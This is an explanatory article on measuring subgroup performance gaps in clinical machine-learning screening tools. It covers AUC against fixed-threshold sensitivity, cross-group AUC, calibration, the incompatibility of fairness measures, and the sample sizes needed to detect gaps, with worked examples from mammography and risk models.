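# How the accuracy of clinical machine-learning screening tools differs by age, gender and ethnicity

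## What does a screening classifier do, and what is a subgroup performance gap?

A screening classifier is a machine-learning model that gives each person a score for a disease and flags the people whose score reaches a threshold. Developers train these models on mammograms, retinal photographs, chest X-rays, speech recordings and health records, and some health services already use them. A classifier's error rates can differ by age, gender and ethnicity. A subgroup performance gap is a difference in any measure of performance between groups defined by these characteristics.

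Screening means testing people who have no symptoms. The British government's guide *NHS screening explained* compares it to a sieve: most people pass through, and those who remain have a higher chance of the disease and are offered further tests. Screening does not itself diagnose the disease. It also covers a very different population from a hospital clinic's. According to *A short guide to cancer screening* (WHO's European office, 2022), thousands of people are screened for each person doctors would examine because of symptoms. Most of those screened are healthy. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses as its worked example 894 women awaiting surgery for an ovarian tumour, of whom 434 (49%) had cancer. In German breast screening, the proportion is about 6 in 1,000.

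### One woman's path through a screen

The German programme invites women aged 50 to 69. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 of them at 12 sites that had a commercial classifier called Vara MG. (Some of the authors work for Vara, the company that sells it.)

A radiographer takes four X-ray images of a woman's breasts, two of each. The software uses these and any earlier images to produce scores between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most suspicious. It contains two kinds of model, one tuned to miss few cancers and the other to raise few false alarms, each with its own threshold. Vara had set the thresholds beforehand using older German data, so that about 60% of examinations would be tagged "normal", about 1.5% would trigger an alert, and the rest would get neither.

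Two radiologists then read the images independently. A radiologist who uses the software sees the alert only after judging the images unsuspicious, and can accept or reject it. If at least one reader finds the case suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist. If it still looks suspicious after that discussion, the clinic recalls the woman for ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging or other tests. Of every 1,000 women in the study, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 were found to have breast cancer.

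The reference standard here is the laboratory's diagnosis of the tissue, which researchers use to judge whether the tool's answer was right. But a woman who isn't recalled has no biopsy, so researchers can check a "healthy" result only by waiting to see whether she is later diagnosed with cancer. Radiologists in the German study saw 2,233 alerts and rejected 1,156. Eisemann and colleagues could not yet tell how many of the rejected alerts had been right, because that takes two to three years of follow-up.

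The Swedish MASAI trial has had such follow-up. The trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to a scheme in which a classifier's score decided whether one or two radiologists read the images. The scores ran from 1 to 10 and only a 10 led to two readers, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with the classifier and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with the classifier and 73.8% without.

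These Swedish percentages describe radiologists and software working together. Many studies of subgroup gaps test the software alone on stored images, and a gap in its flags may shrink or grow once people act on them. Other classifiers follow much the same steps, but the input may be a voice recording or a list of past diagnoses, and the flags may be reviewed by a nurse or not reviewed at all.

### Counting right and wrong answers

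Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease. It flags 80% of the people who have the disease and 10% of the people who don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Without the disease | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the tool does not flag, here 8,910 out of 9,900, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom the tool does flag, here 990 out of 9,900, or 10%, so specificity and the false positive rate always add up to 100%.

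The positive predictive value, calculated down a column instead of along a row, is the share of flagged people who really have the disease. Here it is 80 out of 1,070, or about 7.5%, so more than nine in ten flagged people are healthy. The value is this low, despite a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, because the disease is rare. If the same tool were used on 10,000 patients of whom 49% were ill, as in the ovarian example, it would flag 3,920 sick people and 510 healthy ones, a predictive value of 88%.

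Predictive value can therefore differ between two groups even when the tool's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in both. If 1% of women and 2% of men have the disease in the table, 7.5% of flagged women and 14% of flagged men will have it.

The two kinds of error cause different harms. According to WHO, a false positive brings anxiety, unnecessary investigations with their own risks, and more work for diagnostic services that may already be stretched. A false negative can lead patients and doctors to dismiss later symptoms, which delays the diagnosis. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical, not statistical, grounds. In their ovarian cancer example, doctors often operate more extensively once the predicted risk of cancer reaches 10%, which means accepting up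 to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. The operating point is the threshold a service adopts, together with the resulting sensitivity and specificity.

To judge a classifier without relying on a single threshold, researchers use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The table's results give one point on this curve, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. The area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The table's population contains 990,000 pairs of one person with the disease and one without (100 times 9,900), and an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the scores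 rank 891,000 of these pairs correctly. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUC, although no patient would then reach a sensible threshold. For the same reason, two groups can have equal AUCs but quite different error rates at a shared threshold.

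### What the group labels record

Age is the easiest of the three characteristics to divide into groups, though researchers use different cutoffs. Eisemann and colleagues compare women in their fifties with women in their sixties. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), which tested three hospital prediction models, sets the threshold for "high age" at 75 in one dataset and 85 in another.

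Data on sex typically come from the male or female entry in a patient's registration record. Many researchers call this column "gender", including Roller and colleagues, who report results for it in two rows, male and female. Gender identity, a person's own sense of their gender, is different, and a column with only those two values cannot record much of it. STANDING Together's *Recommendations for Diversity, Inclusivity, and Generalisability in Artificial Intelligence Health Technologies* list sex and gender as separate attributes, as they do race and ethnicity, and add that the relevant attributes may vary across countries and cultures.

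Race and ethnicity are harder to record consistently. Patients may choose their own category, or a clerk may choose it based on their appearance, and the two may not match. The categories also differ between countries. The American intensive-care data that Roller and colleagues used have the categories White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Other. The census of England and Wales has no Hispanic tick box, and Roller and colleagues' results for two German datasets include no ethnic categories.

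The list of racial and ethnic categories can also change within one country. The United States has a standard for federal race and ethnicity data, which is meant to make figures comparable across federal datasets (Congressional Research Service, *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, 2026). According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024), the 2024 revision requires a single combined question on race and ethnicity and adds a "Middle Eastern or North African" category. The older standard counted those people as White. Whether agencies will adopt the new list is uncertain. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that federal officials were considering not using it, and the Office of Management and Budget (2026), which issues the standard, has given agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans.

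"White" can cover different groups of people in two American datasets, and "Asian" can cover very different groups in an American dataset and a British one. The sections below therefore report each result with the original study's categories and terms, including "gender" where the study means registered sex.

### A gap, an unfairness and a harm

Someone who says that a tool "is biased against older women" may mean that its sensitivity is lower for older women, that nothing justifies the difference, or that older women end up with worse care. Each claim needs separate evidence, but writers often move from one to another without saying so.

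Some terms used to describe subgroup performance have both a statistical and a social meaning, so *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025), which collected 62 fairness metrics from 41 studies, begins with a glossary. "Discrimination" can mean a model's ability to distinguish people who have a condition from those who don't, or it can mean prejudiced treatment. "Bias" can mean a systematic error in a prediction or a consistent disadvantage to a group of people.

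A performance gap is a measurement and does not by itself show that a model is unfair. Roller and colleagues tested an intensive-care model that predicts death in hospital. Its AUC was 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients, a statistically significant difference. The AUC was 0.90 for men and 0.88 for women, which was not a significant difference.

We can't call a gap unjustified without knowing something about its cause. Matos and colleagues expect performance to vary naturally between groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) gives the mathematical reason: when groups differ in how common a disease is or how it appears, even the best possible predictor will generally score differently on them. In the German mammography study, predictive value differed greatly by age among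 women screened with the software's help. About one recall in eight led to a cancer diagnosis at ages 50 to 59, and more than one in four at ages 60 to 69. But the gap was similar among women screened without the software, at about one in nine against nearly one in four. The classifier isn't responsible for the fact that breast cancer is more common in older women, or that younger women are more often at their first screen, where recalls are several times as frequent.

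The reverse also happens, and is probably more worrying. Matos and colleagues cite a well-known American model, examined by Obermeyer and colleagues, that was meant to predict patients' health needs. Its developers used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Black patients had poorer access to care, so the model underestimated their needs. When checked against costs, such a model can look equally accurate for Black and White patients because the reference standard itself is unfair.

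Researchers also disagree about whether equal performance is the right target. Matos and colleagues prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group. They point out that a gap between AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have quite different clinical implications from the same gap between 0.70 and 0.60. They concede that it may still be a problem if a tool benefits everyone but benefits one group less.

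Whether a performance gap harms patients is a separate question. Roller and colleagues define bias as a performance disparity between groups, and call such biases harmful because of the misdiagnosis or poorer care they can cause. Their study used stored records and changed nobody's treatment, so it could not show whether this happened. Pfohl and colleagues judge fairness by what happens to patients when a service acts on a model, and warn that even an accurate model can widen existing disparities.

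Much of what happens to patients in screening has little to do with the classifier. WHO notes that participation tends to be lower in disadvantaged and ethnic minority communities. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% in one group and 70% in another, but only half of the first group attends, against 80% of the second. Of every 100 people with the disease in each group, the screen finds 40 in the first and 56 in the second, so it misses more cases in the group for which the classifier works better. Equity in clinical use means that groups with the same need have comparable detection, follow-up and outcomes. A table of sensitivities cannot establish this without evidence from the clinics that use the tool.

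## How do AUC and sensitivity at a fixed threshold measure a gap, and why can they disagree?

Studies of subgroup gaps mostly report each group's AUC, its sensitivity and false positive rate at some threshold, or both. The AUC depends only on how the scores rank people, so a study that reports nothing else may find no gap even when the tool misses many more sick women than sick men.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that fixing a gap in ranking requires a better model, whereas developers can address a gap in error rates by adjusting the threshold. Among the 133 imaging models they tested, those for chest X-rays showed racial gaps mainly in error rates.

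### What a subgroup AUC compares

*Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) gives the formal definition, which in slightly simplified notation is

AUC(w) = P( h(X) > h(X′) | X in w, X′ in w, Y = 1, Y′ = 0 )

Here w is the subgroup, h(X) is the model's score for a patient with characteristics X, and Y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. To calculate the AUC for women over 70, a researcher pairs every woman in that group who has the disease with every woman in the group who doesn't, then finds the share of pairs in which the woman with the disease has the higher score.

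The AUC for women over 70 does not use scores from men or younger women. If the model lowered the score of every woman over 70 by 0.4, their order would stay the same and so would their AUC, but fewer of them would reach a threshold that the clinic uses for everybody.

The AUC also includes thresholds that no screening programme would use. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) writes it as an integral, which amounts to averaging the sensitivity over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. The German breast screening programme recalls about 4% of women, and no such programme would accept a false positive rate of 60%. Yet the part of the ROC curve around 60% counts as much towards the AUC as an equally wide part around 4%.

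A third limitation is that the AUC depends on how varied the group is. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives an example from map data, where the distance to the nearest geological fault predicts the location of points with an AUC of 0.89. Within 20 km of a fault, where distances vary less, the AUC falls to 0.79. Similarly, a model that relies heavily on age can have a lower AUC among patients who are all in their seventies, even if it makes no errors specific to that group.

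### Three meanings of "a fixed operating point"

Suppose that in group A the scores of healthy people follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of people with the disease follow N(1.5,1). In group B every score is 0.4 lower (a score shift), so healthy people's scores follow N(−0.4,1) and sick people's scores follow N(1.1,1). The scores of sick and healthy people are equally far apart in both groups, so the AUC is 0.856 in both.

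A paper that gives sensitivity "at a fixed operating point" for these two groups may have set the threshold in any of three ways:

| How the threshold is set | Threshold (A, B) | Sensitivity (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for everyone, here 1.28 | 1.28, 1.28 | 59%, 43% | 10%, 4.6% |
| One number for everyone, chosen to give 90% specificity overall | 1.11, 1.11 | 65%, 50% | 13%, 6.6% |
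| A separate number for each group, chosen to give 90% specificity in that group | 1.28, 0.88 | 59%, 59% | 10%, 10% |

The simplest practice is to fix one threshold in advance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses 0.5, and compares each subgroup's sensitivity and specificity with those of all the patients outside it. In the worked example, a fixed threshold of 1.28 misses 413 of every 1,000 sick people in group A and 571 of every 1,000 in group B. But group B has fewer false alarms, with 46 for every 1,000 healthy people compared with 100 in group A. Whether group B is worse off overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

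Setting 90% specificity for the whole population still means one shared threshold, but its value depends on who is in the population. The table is based on equal numbers of healthy people in the two groups. If a tenth of the healthy people belonged to group B, the threshold would be 1.25 and the sensitivities would be 60% and 44%. Two hospitals using the same software and the same rule could therefore get different sensitivities for the same group because they serve different mixes of patients.

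With group-specific thresholds the gap disappears, which is the right result if the clinic uses a separate threshold for each group. But if the clinic uses one threshold for everyone, a study that resets the threshold for each group to report "sensitivity at 90% specificity" will miss a shift in scores between groups, because it measures only how well the tool ranks patients within each group. I think this is the easiest of the three procedures to misread, because its results table looks just like one for a shared threshold.

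A plot of the scores would make the shift obvious. Van Calster and colleagues consider 32 performance measures and name a plot of predicted probabilities for people with and without the outcome as one of the few essential things to report. Drawn separately for each group, it would show both of B's curves to the left of A's.

Equal AUCs don't guarantee equal sensitivity even when each group has its own threshold. Suppose healthy people's scores in group C again follow N(0,1), but sick people's scores are more spread out, perhaps because the group has both very mild and very advanced cases. If the sick people's scores have a mean of 2.37 and a standard deviation of 2, the AUC is still 0.856. At 90% specificity, sensitivity is 71% in group C and 59% in group A. At a false positive rate of 40%, however, it is lower in C (86%) than in A (89%). The two ROC curves cross, which the AUC doesn't show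 because it averages sensitivity over all false positive rates.

### When the ranking itself is worse

In the score-shift example, group B had more missed cases but fewer false alarms. A group can also do worse on both. In a hypothetical group D, healthy people have scores of N(0.2,1) and sick people N(1.0,1), so the two curves overlap much more than in group A, and the AUC is 0.714. At the shared threshold of 1.28, sensitivity is 39% in D and 59% in A, and the false positive rate is 14% in D and 10% in A.

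Moving D's threshold only trades missed cases for false positives, or the reverse. Limiting its false positive rate to 10% lowers its sensitivity to about 32%, and raising its sensitivity to 59% increases its false positive rate to 28%.

But a lower AUC does not always mean lower sensitivity at the shared threshold. If all of D's scores were 0.6 higher, its AUC would still be 0.714, but its sensitivity would be 63%, slightly better than A's, and its false positive rate would be 32%. A comparison of sensitivities means little without the false positive rates, because someone who saw only the sensitivities would conclude that the tool worked better for D.

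*Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) tested a diabetes model on 1,285,783 people in an American health survey and found a large gap in ranking between age groups. The AUC was 0.742 at ages 18 to 39 and 0.607 at 60 and over. The difference between men and women was small and not statistically significant (0.723 and 0.712). For example, if the scores in both age groups followed normal curves of equal spread, thresholds that flagged 10% of the healthy people in each group would find 36% of the younger people with diabetes and 18% of the older ones.

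A real service would probably use one threshold for everyone, and the age groups could then compare very differently. Diabetes is more common in older people, and a model that includes age will usually give them higher scores. At a shared threshold, sensitivity could well be higher in older people than in younger people, but with many more false alarms. We can't tell from the AUCs whether this happens.

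### Ranking people across groups

Clinics often have too few appointments for everyone who might benefit. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe the task as picking the top *k* patients, where *k* may depend on resources. A sick person in one group then competes for a place with healthy people in every other group, but a subgroup AUC leaves out these comparisons.

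Kallus and Zhou proposed a measure of them, the cross-group AUC or xAUC:

xAUC(a, b) = P( score of a sick person from group a > score of a healthy person from group b )

Two groups have two xAUCs, and a difference between them means that sick people in one group are ranked below healthy people in the other more often than the reverse. When the scores are normally distributed, xAUC(a, b) is Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)), where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of sick people in a, μ₀ and σ₀ are those of healthy people in b, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the score-shift example, a sick person from A outranks a healthy person from B with probability Φ(1.9/√2), or 0.91, and a sick person from B outranks a healthy person from A with probability Φ(1.1/√2), or 0.78. The xAUCs differ by 0.13 even though the subgroup AUCs are identical.

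The measure grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica alleged racial bias because the error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Equivant, the company behind the score, responded partly by pointing to equal AUCs within the two groups. Kallus and Zhou trained their own score on COMPAS data and found a slightly higher AUC for Black defendants (0.737) than for white ones (0.701). Yet their model ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who went on to commit a violent offence in only 60% of pairs. When the defendant who did not reoffend was white and the violent reoffender was Black, it ranked 81% of pairs correctly.

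They found a milder version of this in heart disease. Their model used seven variables to predict coronary heart disease over ten years in 4,658 participants of the Framingham study, a long-running American study of heart health. The AUC was 0.768 for both women and men. But the model scored a man who developed the disease as higher risk than a woman who didn't in 79.5% of pairs, while it scored a woman who developed it as higher risk than a man who didn't in 73.7%.

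That is not necessarily unfair to women. Men in such studies tend to have more heart disease, and a model that gives them higher scores for that reason will show a gap in xAUC. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when the frequency of the outcome differs between groups, treating an xAUC gap as unfair assumes that a random person from each group should face a similar risk of being misranked.

xAUC is also impractical with many groups because it needs a separate number for each combination, so three ethnic groups give nine numbers and ten would give a hundred. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes one number per group instead. This group-level AUC, or gAUC, is calculated from every pair of a sick and a healthy person in which at least one belongs to the group. The paper also defines a matching gCI,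 based on the concordance index (CI). The CI is similar to the AUC but takes account of time, so in a pair of patients, the one who becomes ill earlier should have the higher predicted risk.

Wang and colleagues applied both measures to PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equation for the risk of cardiovascular disease. Their test set came from American health records and included 166,088 people, of whom 2,934 developed atherosclerotic disease (caused by narrowed arteries) during follow-up.

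| Group | CI within group | gCI | AUC within group | gAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

The within-group columns show almost no difference by race or ethnicity, while the group-level columns show clear differences. This supports looking across groups, but the two group-level measures give opposite results. PREVENT ranks Asian and Hispanic patients better than others by gCI but worse by gAUC. For people with public insurance, gCI is lower than the within-group figure and gAUC is much higher. Wang and colleagues call the two patterns "related but not identical", which seems to understate the disagreement. I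 would not base a judgment about any group on either number until someone has explained the reversal.

The simplification also hides the difference between the groups in the score-shift example. If groups A and B are the same size and have the same number of ill people, the gAUC is 0.849 for both. Pairs of a sick person from B and a healthy person from A are harder to rank correctly, and pairs of a sick person from A and a healthy person from B are easier, but both kinds count towards both groups' totals. The gAUC treats a pair the same whether the group's member is the sick person or the healthy one, so it misses the asymmetry that xAUC was designed to find. Wang and colleagues say that gAUC should not be used alone, that it doesn't capture calibration, and that estimates for small groups are very uncertain.

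### Why the overall AUC is not an average of the subgroup AUCs

It seems natural to think that a model with an AUC of 0.856 in each of two groups must have an AUC of 0.856 overall. It usually doesn't, because the overall figure includes the cross-group pairs. Kallus and Zhou prove that the overall AUC is a weighted sum over all combinations of groups:

AUC = Σₐ Σ_b (share of sick people who are in a) × (share of healthy people who are in b) × xAUC(a, b)

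When a and b are the same group, xAUC(a, b) is that group's own AUC. With equal group sizes and equal prevalence, each of the four combinations in the score-shift example has a weight of one quarter, and the overall AUC is 0.851, below either group's own AUC. If the disease affects 2% of group A and 1% of group B, the overall AUC is 0.862, above both. If it affects 1% of A and 2% of B, the overall AUC is 0.840. The three cases use the same model and scores and differ only in each group's prevalence.

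*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023), a paper on measures of causal effect, collects several definitions of collapsibility. Under one of them, a measure is collapsible over a variable if its overall value is a weighted average of its values at each level of that variable. Sensitivity is collapsible because overall sensitivity is the average of the subgroup sensitivities, weighted by each group's share of the sick people. The AUC is not, because it is calculated from pairs of patients rather than individual patients, and some pairs contain patients from different groups, which the subgroup AUCs leave out.

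A model's overall AUC can be higher than its AUC in every subgroup. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* constructs an example in which a predictor has an AUC of 0.73 over a whole map, but 0.47 and 0.50 in its two halves. The predictor can tell one half from the other but does no better than chance within either. A diabetes model could get part of its overall AUC in the same way, by ranking seventy-year-olds with diabetes above healthy twenty-five-year-olds. That has some value when screening all adults, but it won't help a doctor decide which seventy-year-olds to test. The overall AUC is therefore a poor benchmark for a subgroup.

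### Calibration by group

AUC and xAUC use only the order of the scores. If the scores are meant to be probabilities, we can also check whether they are correct. A model is calibrated within groups if, in each group, 5% of the people it gives a 5% risk have the disease, and the same holds at every other level of risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) bases its search for poorly served subgroups mainly on calibration.

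The score-shift example looks different when we consider calibration. Suppose first that 1% of people in each group have the disease. By Bayes' rule, a person with a score of exactly 1.28 has a 2.2% chance of being ill in group A and a 3.9% chance in group B. People in B must therefore reach a higher risk before the tool flags them.

Now suppose that 1.8% of group A has the disease, while the prevalence in group B is still 1%. A score of 1.28 then corresponds to a risk of about 3.9% in both groups. The risks are nearly equal at every other score too, because the 0.4 shift in scores almost exactly offsets the difference in prevalence. The sensitivities, however, are still 59% in group A and 43% in group B.

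People can disagree about whether the tool is acceptable, and measuring the model more precisely won't settle the disagreement. Someone who thinks people at equal risk should get equal treatment will object to the tool when prevalence is equal, but accept it when prevalence is 1.8% in one group and 1% in the other. Someone who thinks sick people should have the same chance of detection in either group will object in both cases, because B's sensitivity is 16 percentage points lower in each.

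Calibration within groups is not a very demanding standard. Kallus and Zhou cite work showing that ordinary training tends to produce it as a by-product. Calibration also doesn't require the model to distinguish between people in the same group. If 1% of women and 2% of men had a disease, a model that gave every woman a risk of 1% and every man a risk of 2% would be perfectly calibrated by sex, but its AUC would be 0.5 within each sex.

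### Why the measures cannot all be equal

If a disease is more common in one group than in another, no tool that both finds cases and raises false alarms can keep all three of sensitivity, false positive rate and positive predictive value equal between the groups.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *p* be the prevalence in a group of *N* people. The tool correctly flags *N* × *p* × sensitivity of them. If the positive predictive value is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the number of healthy people, *N* × (1 − *p*), gives the rate:

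FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same PPV, every term on the right side of the equation is equal except *p*/(1 − *p*), so their false positive rates must differ whenever their prevalences do.

A tool can have the same sensitivity and PPV in two groups but different false positive rates if the disease is more common in one group. Suppose each group has 10,000 people, and the tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 10% in both. In the first group, 2% (200 people) have the disease. The tool finds 160 of them and, at a PPV of 10%, also flags 1,440 of the 9,800 healthy people, a false positive rate of 14.7%. In the second group, 1% (100 people) have the disease. The tool finds 80 of them and flags 720 of the 9,900 healthy people, a rate of 7.3%. A healthy person in the first group is therefore about twice as likely to get a false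 alarm. Changing the thresholds could remove that difference, but then the sensitivity or the PPV would no longer be equal.

The conflict disappears if the groups have equal prevalence or if the tool raises no false alarms. With no false alarms, the PPV is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. In practice, screening tools do raise false alarms, and age groups in particular often differ a lot in prevalence.

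Kallus and Zhou credit the incompatibility of calibration with equal error rates to Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) and to *Inherent trade-offs in the fair determination of risk scores* (2016) by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. Chouldechova studied the prediction of reoffending, where the equation helps to explain how ProPublica and Equivant could both cite correct figures. Kleinberg and his colleagues studied the scores themselves, without a threshold. They showed that scores calibrated within each group cannot also have equal averages across groups both among sick people and among healthy people, unless prevalence is equal or prediction is perfect.

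These results show that the groups must differ on at least one measure, but they don't excuse a gap of any size, because the equation gives the size of the difference for a particular pair of groups. If the prevalences are 1.0% and 1.1%, equal sensitivity and equal PPV require one group's false positive rate to be only about a tenth higher than the other's. False positive rates of 5% and 15% in those groups would be much further apart than the equation requires.

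### Choosing among sixty-two metrics

Since the measures conflict, researchers have to choose among them. Matos and colleagues collected 62 metrics, 15 of which don't use the reference standard. One of these, statistical parity, compares the share of people flagged in each group. The other 47 metrics compare the model's output with the reference standard, and Matos and colleagues consider them justified if one accepts that standard as fair.

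Twenty-one of the 47 use the predicted probabilities directly. Of these, 11 measure ranking, 5 calibration and 5 overall performance. The other 26 need a threshold. Most of them compare sensitivity, the false positive rate or a similar share of right or wrong predictions, and 7 use a summary such as accuracy. Only one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility, by weighing the true positives in each group against the harm of the false positives.

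Only 18 of the 62 metrics were designed for health care, and about half of the 41 source papers came from AI venues. The later version in The Lancet Digital Health, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), lists 63 metrics from 42 studies, including 19 designed for health care and still only one that measures clinical utility. It criticises the field for relying too much on metrics that need a threshold.

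Patients in a screening service experience the errors made at its threshold, so sensitivity and the false positive rate at that threshold are hard to do without. They become misleading when a study picks a threshold that no clinic would use, or sets a different one for each group without saying so. The AUC for each group is still needed, because it helps to show whether a gap at the threshold comes from a shift in scores or from poorer ranking.

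A fairness audit can miss a real gap even when its measures are well chosen. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests such audits on synthetic data where the true disparity is known, lists three explanations for an audit that finds nothing. There may be no disparity, the audit may have looked at the wrong features, or the subgroup may have been too small for the test to detect a disparity, and the printed result looks the same in each case.

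## When is a measured gap larger than chance would produce?

Researchers can measure a tool's sensitivity only on people who have the disease. A screening study may include thousands of people from each ethnic group, but if only a few dozen people in a group have the disease, the precision of the sensitivity estimate for that group depends on those few dozen.

Suppose 5,000 women from one group attend breast screening and 8 in every 1,000, or 40 women, have cancer. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or 6.3 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 68% to 92%. A false positive rate of 10% would have a margin of error of only 0.8 points, because it is calculated from the 4,960 women without cancer. The AUC is calculated from women with and without cancer, so the small number of cancers limits its precision too. An AUC of 0.85 would have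 a 95% interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.93 by a standard formula.

*An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (Bujang, 2023) tabulates how many people a study must recruit for a given precision. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% with an interval 10 percentage points wide, a study needs 395 people if 40% of them, or 158, have the disease. If only 8 in 1,000 participants had cancer, the study would need 19,750 participants to include 158 with the disease.

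Detecting a difference between two groups takes far more. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (a true difference of the stated size would be significant in four studies out of five), the number of sick people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities. For 80% against 85%, this gives about 900 cancers per group, or over 110,000 women per group.

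### Gaps between groups that perform equally

When comparing more than two groups, many studies subtract the lowest sensitivity from the highest. This gap can't be negative, and chance alone will nearly always make it positive. The table shows the average gap when the true sensitivity is 80% in every group.

| Cancers per group | Women screened per group | 95% interval | Chance gap, 2 groups | Chance gap, 4 groups | Chance gap, 10 groups |
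|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5,000 | 68–92% | 7.1 points | 13.0 points | 19.5 points |
| 160 | 20,000 | 74–86% | 3.6 points | 6.5 points | 9.7 points |
| 900 | 112,500 | 77–83% | 1.5 points | 2.7 points | 4.1 points |

In a study with 40 cancers in each of four ethnic groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 13 points, even if the tool worked equally well for all of them.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising the differences between groups, including best minus worst, best divided by worst, and the variance. All six overstated the true differences, and in simulations that divided a fixed number of people evenly between the groups, the error grew with the number of groups. A tool could therefore look less fair by ethnicity than by sex only because ethnicity was divided into ten categories and sex into two.

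A simple correction for the variance is to subtract the average sampling variance of the groups. Lum and colleagues tried a version of this on a model that predicts income from census data. The model's sensitivity had appeared to vary significantly by race and by age, but after the correction they could no longer rule out zero variation.

### Testing a gap step by step

The first step in comparing two groups is to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between them. Readers often check whether the groups' separate intervals overlap, but that test is too strict. With 600 cancers in each group and sensitivities of 80% and 85%, the separate intervals of 77–83% and 82–88% overlap, yet the interval for the difference runs from 0.7 to 9.3 percentage points and excludes zero.

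When there are more groups, or several images per patient, researchers usually use the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the test set, putting each one back after the draw, until they have a new set as large as the old one. Some patients appear in it twice and others not at all. They recalculate every group's sensitivity and repeat the procedure, often 1,000 times.

The draw has to take whole patients, with all their images. Two X-rays of one person's chest look alike, and a tool that misses the disease in one will probably miss it in the other, so the second image adds little information. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* (Ying, Maguire and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the method on data in which 49 eyes, from 29 infants, had an eye disease of premature babies that was severe enough for referral.

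Lotfinia and colleagues tested how much results change when each image, rather than each patient, is treated as a separate observation. They shuffled the race labels among their chest X-ray patients so that any gap between groups was due to chance. A sound test should then give p < 0.05 about 5% of the time. When they resampled patients, this happened in 5% of tests on false positive rates and 6 to 7% of tests on sensitivities and AUCs. When they counted each image separately, it happened in 52% of tests on false positive rates, 21% on sensitivities and 13% on AUCs. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* had no information on which images came from the same patient, so its intervals treat every image as independent and are probably too narrow.

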